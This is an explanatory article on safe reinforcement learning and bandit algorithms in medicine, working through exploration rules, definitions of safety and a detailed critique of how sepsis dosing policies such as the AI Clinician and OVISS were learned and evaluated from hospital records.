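# Safe sequential decision making where errors fall on people, data are scarce and there is no simulator

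## Learning to decide when mistakes fall on people

Safe sequential decision making is the study of how to make repeated choices and learn from their results while keeping the harm done along the way within limits. It draws on statistics, control engineering and machine learning. Its two main families of methods, bandit algorithms and reinforcement learning (RL), learn by trying actions and observing the results. Web companies use them to choose advertisements, where a bad trial loses a click. Hospitals, public agencies, farm advisers and health apps face choices of the same mathematical form, but a bad trial there can injure someone or withhold help they need. Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Ads*, coined the term "advertisement fallacy" for applying methods from online advertising to government services unchanged.

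### A dose every four hours

A doctor in intensive care might set the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure and review it every four hours. The *state* is what the doctor knows about the patient before each decision, such as blood pressure, heart rate, laboratory results and earlier doses. The *action* is the dose. The *reward* is a number that stands for the outcome people want, such as 1 if the patient leaves hospital alive and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The hospital's current practice is also a policy, even if nobody has written it down. It is called the *baseline policy* when it serves as the standard that a new policy must not fall below.

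Choosing the reward is difficult. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, points out that death is an important but sparse outcome, and that a reward for short hospital stays can favour sending people home too early.

Each dose affects the patient now and also changes the condition in which the doctor finds them four hours later. The standard model for such problems is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action. It assumes that the past affects what happens next only through the present state and action. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that one can always make this assumption true by treating the patient's whole history as the state, though such a state may be too large to work with. Reinforcement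 learning is learning a policy for these decisions, with the aim of maximizing the expected sum of rewards over the whole course of treatment.

If the action affects only the immediate outcome, the problem is a *bandit*. A doctor who gives each new patient one of three treatments, once, faces a bandit problem. If the doctor first looks at the patient's age and history, the problem is a *contextual bandit*, which is an MDP with a single decision per person. In a public works example from Henderson and colleagues, choosing which buildings to inspect this year is a bandit problem, while planning a maintenance schedule that keeps future costs low calls for RL.

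The usual measure of a learning algorithm is *regret*, the expected total reward of the best policy minus that of the algorithm over the same T decisions. An algorithm learns successfully by this measure if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average regret per decision shrinks towards zero. To achieve this, it has to *explore*, which means sometimes taking an action to learn about it even though another looks better at the time. This is *online learning*, in which the policy changes while it is in use on people. *Offline learning* uses only past records. It depends on *coverage*, the degree to which the records contain the actions a new policy would take in the situations where it would take them. It also depends on off-policy evaluation, which uses data gathered under one policy to estimate how well another would perform. Zhao reports that most RL in healthcare is offline because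 unsafe exploration on patients is unacceptable.

### Two rules for exploring

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates exploration with an example of three actions, which can be read as medical treatments that succeed or fail. Doctors have given treatment A to 1,000 people with 600 successes, treatment B to 1,000 people with 400 successes, and treatment C to five people with two successes. A greedy rule, which always takes the action with the best average so far, would give A to every future patient. Doctors would then never learn whether C is better, because five patients are far too few to tell.

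Upper-confidence-bound rules rank actions by an optimistic estimate, which is higher for actions that have been tried less. The simplest, UCB1, tries every action once, then always takes the action with the highest total of average reward plus a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of decisions so far and n is the number of times that action has been tried. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) traces optimism to Lai and Robbins in 1985 and the rule itself to Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer in 2002. In the example, the totals are about 0.72 for A, 0.52 for B and 2.14 for C, so the next patient receives C. If C keeps succeeding in 40% of cases, UCB1 gives it to roughly 140 more people before returning to A, and about 28 fewer of them recover than would have on A.

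Thompson sampling, first proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, replaces the bonus with a random draw. It starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution expressing a belief about each success rate before the new data arrive. A flat prior treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and each success or failure then updates the distribution by Bayes' rule. A's distribution is by now a narrow peak near 0.6, while C's is still broad. For each new patient, the algorithm draws one success rate per treatment from these distributions and gives the treatment with the highest draw. It therefore chooses each treatment with the current probability that it is the best, which is about 0.82 for A, 0 for B and 0.18 for C. Unlike a rule that explores by picking treatments at random, it gives B to almost no patients.

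UCB1 has a strong theoretical guarantee, but it is meant for long runs. After t decisions, the expected regret from each inferior action is at most 8 ln t / Δ plus a small constant, where Δ is the gap between that action's average reward and the best action's. If two treatments have success rates that differ by 0.2, the bound after 100 patients allows a loss of about 185 successes, although giving all 100 the worse treatment would lose only 20. The bound stays above the loss from always giving the worse treatment until about 1,460 patients. Gazi and colleagues write more generally that algorithms with regret guarantees may still perform very poorly early on, when data are limited, and that this matters most in settings such as healthcare.

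### Why success in games and racing does not carry over

The best-known achievements of reinforcement learning come from places where early failure harms no one. OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, learned by playing against itself. It trained for ten months on batches of about two million frames every two seconds (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). OpenAI put the total at about 45,000 years of play. Gran Turismo Sophy learned to race in a video game, where it lost some reward when it hit a wall. It trained on 10 to 20 PlayStations with up to 20 cars on each, and within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the human players in the reference data (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022, *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*). It then trained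 for at least nine more days, reaching a total of more than 45,000 driving hours, to gain tenths of a second.

A doctor has 18 dose decisions to learn from when a patient spends three days in intensive care, and 1,800 after a hundred such patients. Even 1,800 is far fewer than the roughly 20,000 decisions OpenAI Five could learn from in a single game of Dota 2.

Gazi and colleagues attribute much of the gap between RL research and practice to two challenges. The first is that the algorithm cannot interact extensively with the real environment or with a faithful simulator of it. The risks of harming people, burdening them or driving them away limit exploration. Someone who finds a health app tiresome may delete it, which also ends the data collection. The second challenge is that the environment changes so much between deployments that the algorithm needs updating before its next use. Patients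 in a new trial differ from those in the last one, treatments and phones change, and the effects of an action may change with them. Gran Turismo Sophy faced neither challenge. Its simulator was the game in which it would race, the physics stayed the same, and its developers deployed a policy that did no further learning.

Dota 2 is a less clean case, because its publisher released new versions of the game during the project. The team moved to one of them eight days before the match against the champions. Berner and colleagues handled the changes by transferring the old network into the new setting and training it further, which they did more than twenty times in ten months. They could tolerate change because new experience was easy to generate. In health support, change and scarce data make each other worse, because a change makes old data less useful and new data arrive only a few decisions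 per person per day. In a clinical trial, the designers often also have to fix the algorithm in advance, since altering it midway can invalidate the results. A common remedy for scarce data is to pool data across people, which steadies early decisions but pulls them towards what suits the average person.

### What a hundred people can show

Suppose a hospital tries a new policy on 100 patients and sees no serious harm. If the true rate of harm is π, the chance of seeing none among n independent patients is (1 − π)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of π at which this chance falls to 5%. It equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 2.95% for 100 patients. The shortcut 3/n, called the "rule of three", gives nearly the same answer. So seeing no serious harm in 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of about one in 33. Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the exact limit in *Statistical design considerations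 for pilot studies* and warn against inferring from such limited data that a treatment is harmless.

Drug regulators use the same arithmetic. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline for long-term drugs against conditions that are not life-threatening, accepts 100 patients treated for a year as part of the safety evidence. It states that if none of them has a serious event, there is reasonable assurance that the rate is no greater than 3%. It anticipates that about 1,500 people in total will be treated before approval, and does not expect trials to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three would require about 3,000 people with no events.

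The numbers are even less favourable for a learning algorithm. The calculation assumes that all 100 patients faced the same risk, but an online algorithm changes its policy as it learns, so the last patient may receive treatment that few of the others tested. A policy also treats different people differently. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also holds within subgroups. The limits widen quickly in these smaller groups. If the 100 patients fall into ten groups of ten, a group with no harm could still have a true harm rate of 26%.

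### Four meanings of "safe"

Researchers use "safe" for several properties, four of which matter most when errors fall on people. *Baseline safety* means that a new policy is, with high probability, no worse on average than current practice. The probability refers to the data, so a procedure that works at the 95% level approves a worse policy at most 5% of the time. A *stepwise harm limit* is a safety constraint (a limit on harm that the policy must respect whatever the reward) that applies at every decision. *Tail protection* concerns the people who do worst. A common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome over a chosen worst fraction of cases. *Recoverability* means that later action can undo any harm the policy causes.

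An invented example shows how much these can differ. A hospital compares four new dosing policies with its current one, on 100 patients each, and scores every patient's recovery from 0 to 10. The average score must be at least that of the current policy, blood pressure must stay within a set range after every dose, the ten lowest scores must average at least as high as the ten lowest under the current policy, and no patient may suffer permanent kidney damage. The example treats the figures as the true long-run results, so there is no statistical uncertainty.

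| Policy | Average score | Average of worst ten | Patients whose pressure left the range | Permanent kidney damage | Requirement it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 5.8 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Low dose | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | baseline safety |
| Large first dose | 6.8 | 5.0 | 5 | 0 | stepwise harm limit |
| Early stop | 7.3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | tail protection |
| Long course | 6.8 | 4.8 | 0 | 2 | recoverability |

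Each new policy meets three of the four requirements and fails one, so no requirement follows from the other three. The long course is the most troubling policy because its average score among the worst ten patients, 4.8, looks better than current practice even though two of them lose their kidney function. Those two score 0, and the other eight score 6.

The exact form of the limit also matters. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common forms. One of the most popular is a cap on the expected total harm over a course of treatment, partly because it has the same mathematical structure as the reward and so suits existing algorithms. The large first dose, which causes an average of 0.05 breaches per patient, would meet a cap of 0.1 on that average but fail a rule that forbids any breach at any step. Zhao thinks limits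 on the average may not be enough where a rare violation is severe. He also advises against expressing a firm clinical exclusion only as a large negative reward, because enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh the penalty.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) notes that standard exploration methods assume an environment in which "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". It instead requires recoverability, meaning that whenever the experiment stops, some return plan leads back to the starting state with at least a chosen probability. The paper's counterexamples rule out simpler definitions. Safety cannot be defined action by action, because the same action can be harmless in one sequence and ruinous in another, just as a dose may be harmless once and toxic when repeated. It is also not enough for a way back to exist if nobody knows which way it is, as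 when a doctor has two possible antidotes and does not know which one works.

A test on simulated Martian terrain suggests that algorithms need both to stay within a safety limit and to check that they can return. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes (2016)*, a rover that obeyed the safety limit but didn't check whether it could return soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. A version that checked only whether it could return treated every place as reachable and explored unsafely.

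### Why some knowledge has to come first

All four definitions leave open how an algorithm can know that an action is safe before anyone has tried it. It cannot learn this from data alone. Suppose hospital records contain doses of up to 10 units, and an algorithm must decide whether to give 20. In one possible world 20 units cures the patient, and in another it kills. Both worlds produce the same records, however many more patients receive 10 units, so an algorithm that relies only on the records must behave identically in both until it first gives 20. If it gives that dose, it kills a patient in the second world. If it never does, patients in the first world go without the cure. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

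Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove two results about algorithms that can either act or abstain, where abstaining is always harmless and acting can do unlimited damage. First, if every situation is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss per decision shrinks to zero. Acting risks a disaster that outweighs all later gains, while abstaining may miss a benefit every time. Second, if extreme situations are common enough, an algorithm that always acts on the first round, whatever the situation, can have infinite expected regret. UCB1 explores this way, since it begins by trying every option once.

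Some further assumption is therefore necessary, and Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues sort the options into three kinds. The first is to assume that every error is recoverable, which is false for many harms to people. The second is to let the algorithm ask a human for help, and the third is to supply knowledge at the start. Even with help available, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that in general an algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Its questions can become rare only if the helper's way of deciding is simple enough to learn.

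The knowledge supplied at the start can be modest. Liaw and Plaut assume that abstaining is safe, that acting is beneficial in familiar situations, and that similar situations have similar outcomes, with a limit on how fast the outcome can change. The last assumption allows inference without trial. If 10 units yields an average recovery score of 6, and the average can change by at most 0.5 per unit of dose, then 12 units yields an average of at least 5, which can be established without anyone taking 12 units. A prior can serve a similar purpose if it is informative. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning (2023)* describes an algorithm that combines a strict risk limit with an uninformative prior. The algorithm cannot distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones, so it picks one at random. If nothing bad follows, it treats that action as the safest and never tries another.

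The starting knowledge can also be wrong, and the records may not show it. If the drug turns toxic abruptly at 11 units, the ceiling of 0.5 per unit is false, so the inference about 12 units fails. Yet every record up to 10 units would look the same as if the ceiling were true.

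## Sepsis treatment learned from hospital records

Hospital records describe thousands of treatments that doctors have already given, so an algorithm can learn from them before it treats anyone. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, became the standard test of this idea. Doctors treat the low blood pressure of sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. They disagree on how much of each to give and when, and too much of either can do harm.

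The best-known attempt to learn a dosing policy from records is the AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London and American colleagues published in 2018. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described it as a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. The dispute that followed was mostly about whether anyone can tell from records alone that such a policy would save lives.

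### Building the AI Clinician

The developers trained the system on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston teaching hospital, from which they took 17,083 admissions with sepsis. They kept another 79,073 admissions, from 128 intensive-care units across the United States, for the final test. Each record covered up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis and contained 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. The developers divided each record into four-hour steps and summarised the measurements in each, usually by averaging them.

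A clustering algorithm sorted these four-hour summaries into 750 groups of similar patients, and each group became a state. Two more states stood for death and discharge. Each action combined the total volume of fluid given over four hours with the highest vasopressor dose in that time. Both treatments had five levels, one for no treatment and four for increasing doses, which gave 25 possible actions.

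The developers then counted how often patients moved from each state to each other state after each action. If doctors took a certain action for 40 patients in one state and 10 of them moved to a particular second state, the estimated probability of that move was 25%. The developers dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the system would choose among treatments that doctors gave fairly often. Each record ended with a reward of 100 points for survival or a penalty of 100 for death. A discount factor of 0.99 shrank that final reward or penalty by 1% for each step of delay.

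These pieces make up a Markov decision process, which a computer can solve without trying treatments on patients. The developers used policy iteration, which starts with a random policy and calculates how many points a patient in each state can expect under it. It then switches each state to the action with the best expected result, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. The developers built 500 models from different random samples of 80% of the Boston data and estimated each policy's value on the remaining 20%. They kept the policy whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound.

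The chosen AI policy would have given less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors did. Patients in the test units received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the AI policy. The median estimated value was 56.9 points for the doctors' policy and 84.5 for the AI policy. These values can be roughly converted to death rates. Over a record of 14 steps, about the average length, discounting shrinks a survivor's 100 points to about 88. On that scale, 56.9 points corresponds to a death rate of about 18%, close to the 16.4% of test patients who died in hospital, and 84.5 points corresponds to about 2%. Such a large fall is hard to believe when, as the developers noted, 10 to 15 years of attempts at new sepsis treatments had failed.

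### Reweighting patients

The estimate of 84.5 came from importance sampling, a standard method of off-policy evaluation that gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the new policy would have.

The probability of a patient's whole course of treatment is a product. It contains the probability of the starting state and then, for each step, the probability that the policy chooses the action and the probability that the patient moves to the next state. A new policy changes only the action probabilities, because the patient's body responds to a dose in the same way whoever chose it. Let d(a|s) be the probability that doctors take action a in state s, and p(a|s) the probability under the new policy. In the ratio between the two products everything else cancels, and the patient's weight is

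w = p(a₁|s₁)/d(a₁|s₁) × p(a₂|s₂)/d(a₂|s₂) × … , with one factor for each decision.

If G is the patient's outcome, the estimated value of the new policy is the average of w × G over all patients. The estimate is correct on average because each course of treatment appears in the records with its probability under the doctors' decisions, and multiplying by w converts this to its probability under the new policy. This requires that doctors sometimes take every action the new policy would take, and that the recorded state contain everything that influenced both their choice and the outcome.

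Suppose doctors make ten two-way choices for each patient, each as if by tossing a coin, and a new policy prescribes one option in each state. The chance that all ten of a patient's treatments match the new policy is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Patients whose treatments all match get a weight of 1,024, and everyone else gets a weight of zero. In a database of 10,000 patients, only about ten therefore count toward the estimate for the new policy. If exactly ten match and seven of them survive, the estimated survival rate is 7 × 1,024 / 10,000, or 72%. If 15 match and 12 survive, the estimate is 123%, which is impossible.

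Weighted importance sampling, which the AI Clinician used, avoids such results by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. In the two cases above it gives 70% and 80%. The estimate is somewhat biased in small samples. If only one patient matches, for example, it equals that patient's outcome. The bias disappears as the number of matching patients grows, but an estimate from ten patients is still imprecise. If seven of the ten survive, the 95% confidence interval for the true survival rate runs from 35% to 93%.

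The *effective sample size* measures this shortage and is usually calculated as (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights). Sun and Tang (2025) report it alongside their estimates in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. When all patients have equal weights, the effective sample size equals the number of patients. In the example, it equals the number of matching patients, about ten out of 10,000.

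For the evaluation, the AI Clinician's developers softened their policy so that it took the recommended action 99% of the time and another action 1% of the time. This keeps a patient's weight above zero when the clinician's action differs from the recommended one, but it adds little information. In the coin-toss example, the same softening would raise the effective sample size from about 10 to about 12.

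Real records contain more than ten decisions. If doctors chose at random between two options at each of 14 decisions, one patient in 16,384 would match the policy throughout, so the 3,417 patients whom the developers used to compare their models would contain on average 0.2 matches. Many more patients would match if doctors usually agreed with the policy, but Komorowski and colleagues' figures suggest that agreement was often low. In defence of the system's safety, they report that more than 5% of the recorded treatments matched the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, the share was 5% or less. A patient who passed through three states in a row with a 5% chance of a match in each would have a 1 in 8,000 chance of matching all three.

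The developers expressed uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the same patients, with repeats, and recalculating the estimate each time. Bootstrapping cannot reveal outcomes that none of the heavily weighted patients had. If ten patients carry nearly all the weight and all ten survived, almost every new sample will show nearly perfect survival, although ten survivors are compatible with a true death rate of 26%. The AI policy's estimate is about what one would get if almost every heavily weighted patient had survived. Half of its bootstrap values lay between 84.3 and 87.7 points, and a survivor with a full 72-hour record (18 steps) is worth 84.3 points.

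Choosing the best of 500 models also tends to inflate its estimated performance. If 500 equally good policies had independent estimation errors, the best-looking one would on average appear about three standard errors better than it was. Testing on separate hospitals protects against this effect, but not against a weakness of the estimator, because selection and testing used the same one.

### The policy that gave no drugs

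For comparison, the developers had included a "zero-drug" policy, which never gave fluids or vasopressors. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that this policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. Taken at face value, this would mean that hospitals could save lives by withholding both treatments from all sepsis patients.

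Jeter and colleagues blame the evaluation method for the AI policy's high score. Some very ill patients die despite good treatment, and their deaths lower the doctors' score. If the AI policy would have treated those patients differently, their deaths get almost no weight in the policy's score. A policy can therefore score well by treating the hardest cases differently from doctors.

Komorowski and colleagues reply that the zero-drug result is an artefact, because its evaluation discards every patient who received a drug and so leaves the healthiest. They argue that the AI policy does not benefit in the same way. A strong bias towards healthy patients would have led it to recommend no treatment, but it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. This answers only part of the objection. The AI policy came from the model of transitions between states, so we cannot tell from the drugs it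 recommends which patients receive the most weight in its evaluation. Komorowski and colleagues also concede that the estimator can rank a policy above the doctors just because of which patients match it.

Komorowski and colleagues respond more convincingly to Jeter and colleagues, who tried to repeat their work. Jeter and colleagues trained a similar system, with one-hour steps, on 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. They describe one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended level for hours while their system advised no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues point out that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that one patient proves little. Leaving out untreated patients also removes one of the hardest decisions, whether to start a drug at all.

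As further evidence, the original study reported that death rates were lowest among patients whose average doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose as doses moved further away in either direction. This evidence does not depend on importance sampling, but sicker patients tend to receive unusual doses, so the pattern could appear even if the recommendations were useless. Averaging also hides errors. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that a patient who received one litre too much and later one litre too little counted as having followed the policy.

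They also report that when their model simulated patients under the doctors' policy, it produced a death rate of 22.47%, against an actual rate of 22.5%. This is a useful check on the model's arithmetic, but it tests the model only under the policy that produced the data, and the dispute was about what would happen under a different policy.

### Reasons the record leaves out

An invented example shows how giving no drugs can look best even with unlimited data. Two thousand patients have identical records. Half look well to the doctor at the bedside and half look ill, but nobody records the difference. A drug raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points in both groups, and doctors give it mostly to the patients who look ill.

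| How the patient looks (not recorded) | Patients | Patients given the drug | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 1,000 | 100 | 95% | 85% |
| Ill | 1,000 | 900 | 55% | 45% |

Of the 1,000 patients who received the drug, 590 survived, compared with 810 of the 1,000 who did not. The doctors' overall survival rate is 70%. Importance sampling estimates 81% survival for a policy that never gives the drug and 59% for one that always does, but the true figures are 65% and 75%. The policy that never gives the drug again appears to beat the doctors, although 100 more of these 2,000 patients would die under it. The estimates are wrong because of *confounding*, meaning that an unrecorded fact influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

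If the records had included how each patient looked, the weights would have corrected the error. Only one in ten patients who looked ill went without the drug, so each of those untreated patients would have counted ten times. Each untreated patient who looked well would have counted 1.11 times. The estimate for giving no drug would then have been the correct 65%.

*What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) gives the general condition for a single decision. Records that merge patients whose histories differed when the doctor made the choice are guaranteed to determine a policy's value only if the correct weight for each action is the same for all the merged patients. If the weights differ, adding more patients cannot recover the missing information. The invented case fails this condition because the correct weights for untreated patients are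 10 and 1.11, so even two million records with the same omission would give the same wrong answer.

### Predicting outcomes instead

Other estimators reduce the shortage of matching patients. *Fitted Q-evaluation* learns to predict outcomes instead of reweighting whole courses of treatment. It estimates Q(s, a), the points a patient in state s can expect if they receive action a now and the new policy's actions from then on. It begins with a guess, such as zero everywhere. For each recorded step it then calculates a target,

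the reward at this step + 0.99 × the current estimate of Q for the next state and the new policy's action there,

and fits a statistical model to these targets. The improved estimates give new targets, and the process repeats until the estimates settle. The value of the policy is the average of Q over the patients' starting states, with the action the new policy would take in each.

Fitted Q-evaluation can combine parts of different patients' treatment. For example, one patient may have improved after a low dose in the morning, and another, who began the afternoon in that improved condition, may have survived after a high dose. The method can use both records to evaluate a policy of a low dose followed by a high one, even if no patient received that sequence, whereas importance sampling would need a patient who did. But fitted Q-evaluation depends on its model. If doctors almost never gave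 the high dose in that condition, the model must extrapolate the high dose's effect, and any error carries back into the estimates for every earlier step.

*Doubly robust* estimation combines prediction with reweighting. For a single decision, each patient contributes

the predicted outcome under the new policy + w × (actual outcome − predicted outcome for the treatment received).

Suppose a model predicts that 80% of patients will survive on a drug, but when doctors give it to a random half of them, only 70% of those treated survive. For a policy that gives everyone the drug, w is 2 for treated patients and 0 for the rest. The average correction is half of 2 × (70% − 80%), or minus 10 points, which lowers the estimate to the correct 70%. If the prediction had been right, the corrections would have averaged zero even with the wrong weights. The estimate is therefore correct in large samples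 if either the predictions or the doctors' treatment probabilities are correct, which explains the name. Over many decisions, the corrections again use products of weights, so a long course of treatment can still leave very few patients with useful records.

Neither method can recover how the patients looked in the invented case. Fitted Q-evaluation would predict that 81% of untreated patients survive, and the doubly robust correction would not change that prediction because it matches the recorded average. "Doubly robust" means robust to errors in either of two statistical models, but both models still need all the facts on which doctors acted.

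### Pessimism about rare treatments

An algorithm that learns a policy from records can also choose a treatment that looks best only by luck, because it searches for the action with the highest estimated value. If three patients received an unusual dose and all survived, that dose looks perfect. Such an error becomes more likely as the number of rarely used actions grows. In offline learning, the algorithm cannot try the action and discover the mistake.

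Pessimistic methods lower the estimated value of actions that the data support poorly. *Conservative Q-learning* adds a penalty to the error that the algorithm minimises when it fits Q. For each recorded state the penalty is a constant times

ln(sum over all actions of e^Q(s, a)) − Q(s, recorded action).

The logarithm is a smoothed version of the highest action value. Reducing the penalty pushes down the values of actions that look good but seldom occur, and pushes up the values of those that doctors took. A larger constant keeps the learned policy closer to what doctors do. A more direct method, *batch-constrained Q-learning*, excludes any action whose estimated probability under the doctors' policy falls below a threshold. Sun and Tang use it for sepsis. The AI Clinician's rule of dropping transitions that occurred fewer than five times was a simple version of the same idea.

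Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) continue research on keeping policies close to the data in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*. They warn that generalising beyond clinical expertise can produce harmful recommendations, and prove that policies satisfying their constraints stay in safe and reliable regions and perform nearly as well as the best policy the data support. On the MIMIC-III sepsis records, they estimate 78% lower mortality than under the doctors' decisions. Like the AI Clinician's result, this is an estimate from records, and its size is a reason for caution.

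Pessimism helps when a treatment is rare in the records, but it does not correct for confounding. In the invented case, 1,000 patients received the drug and 1,000 did not, so a pessimistic algorithm has plenty of data on both options and penalizes neither much. It would still learn to withhold the drug. An algorithm that is too pessimistic copies current practice, including any mistakes in it.

### Doses paired with the wrong hours

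Averaging data over four-hour steps creates an error even when no measurements are missing. A patient's mean arterial pressure, which doctors usually try to keep at 65 or above, might read 70, 50, 75 and 77 over the four hours from 8 a.m. The doctor starts a vasopressor when the pressure falls to 50, and the pressure recovers. The average for the window is 68, so the data show a patient with an acceptable pressure receiving a vasopressor, although the doctor gave it because the pressure was 50. Jeter and colleagues warned that the AI Clinician could learn from such records to give vasopressors to patients who do not need them.

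The error arises because the summary of the window includes measurements taken after the doctor acted, some of which are results of the treatment. At the bedside, a system advising at noon has only the morning's data to choose a dose for the afternoon. A system trained on doses and measurements from the same window has therefore learned a different task from the one it must do at the bedside.

The remedy is to pair each summary with the treatment in the next window, as Sun and Tang do. Their state at noon contains only what happened before noon, and the action is what doctors gave from noon to 4 p.m. Long steps are still a problem, because a doctor who raises the dose at 3 p.m. may be reacting to something that happened at 2:45. The noon summary cannot contain that event, so the event acts as an unrecorded reason for treatment. Shorter steps reduce the time between the summary and the treatment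 decision.

Komorowski and colleagues accept that their four-hour step is "quite coarse" and call it a compromise between the available data and the speed at which patients change. Nearly all later studies adopted it. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours using the same MIMIC-III patients and the same learning and evaluation procedures. Policies with one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall when a fixed estimate of the doctors' behaviour guided the learning. The pattern changed when they estimated that behaviour another way, so the study does not establish a single best step length.

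Shorter steps also make evaluation harder. An 80-hour record contains 20 four-hour decisions or 80 one-hour decisions. If a policy agreed with doctors 90% of the time, independently at each step, it would match 12% of these records at every four-hour step, but only 0.02% at every one-hour step. Sun and Tang limit the size of the weights to keep the estimates stable, which introduces some bias. They also test each policy on data divided into the other step lengths, so that all the policies are compared on the same tests.

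Such cross-checks matter because ordinary test data can have the same flaw as the training data. According to *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, testing a policy on records divided into time steps in the same way as the training records cannot show how fragile the policy becomes when real decisions come at irregular times.

### When to start vasopressin

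A more recent study narrowed the problem to when to add the drug vasopressin in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. Doctors usually begin treatment with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add vasopressin if blood pressure stays low, but trials offer little evidence on when to add it. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin.

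The rule was learned from the records of 3,608 patients in five Californian hospitals, then tested on those of 628 more patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. In those other hospitals, 87% of patients would have received vasopressin under the rule, compared with the 31% who received it from their doctors. Treatment would also have started earlier, at a median of four hours after the onset of shock instead of five, and at a lower norepinephrine dose, 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37.

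The rule's estimated reward, by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors' overall (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). Among the 628 Californian patients alone, it was 15 points higher, but the interval of −48 to 129 is too wide to tell whether the rule was better or worse.

Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared patients directly, adjusting for recorded differences. They found that when treatment in a given hour agreed with the rule, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91) and the odds of needing a machine to replace kidney function were 53% lower. However, of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and doctors gave it, only 338 (14%) received it in the recommended hour.

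The result depends on modelling choices. The association with lower mortality was no longer statistically significant when the researchers either used two-hour steps or gave every component of the reward equal weight. When they reduced the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91, with an interval that included 1, meaning no effect.

The dependence on the reward is troubling because its original values are hard to defend. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal by clinicians, lists them. Death subtracted 20 points, each hour of survival added one, and improvements in blood pressure, organ function and other measures added a few more. Without those other measures, a patient who left intensive care after 24 hours had the same score as one who died after 44. Jeter and colleagues had criticised the AI Clinician for rewarding only survival and ignoring blood pressure, and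 Komorowski and colleagues had answered that improving such short-term measures can worsen survival. OVISS rewards both, which requires choosing how many points each is worth.

The learning method was fitted Q-iteration, which works like fitted Q-evaluation except that its targets use the next action with the highest estimated value instead of the one a fixed policy would take. The Bottom Line also notes that the method could select actions that doctors had never taken in a given state, with no penalty for doing so. Pessimism helps most in this situation.

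Confounding is a more basic problem. Doctors may have known where an infection was and how soon a surgeon could treat its source, but the model included neither fact. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain their result, a measure called the *E-value*. For a risk ratio R above 1, it equals R + √(R(R − 1)). When the outcome is common, statisticians approximate R by the square root of the odds ratio. Here the inverted odds ratio is 1/0.81, or 1.23, so R is about 1.11 and the E-value is 1.46. A factor that made patients 1.46 times as likely to receive treatment in line with the rule, and had an equally strong link to survival, could account for the whole association. For the weaker end of the confidence interval, 0.91, the E-value is about 1.27. In patients this ill, unrecorded factors could easily be this strong.

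The researchers also looked for effects that should not exist. For example, they tested whether following the rule predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours, and found no significant association. This kind of check can expose some faults in the analysis, but it would miss the confounding in the invented case above, because patients who look ill are more likely to die but no more likely to die in an odd-numbered hour.

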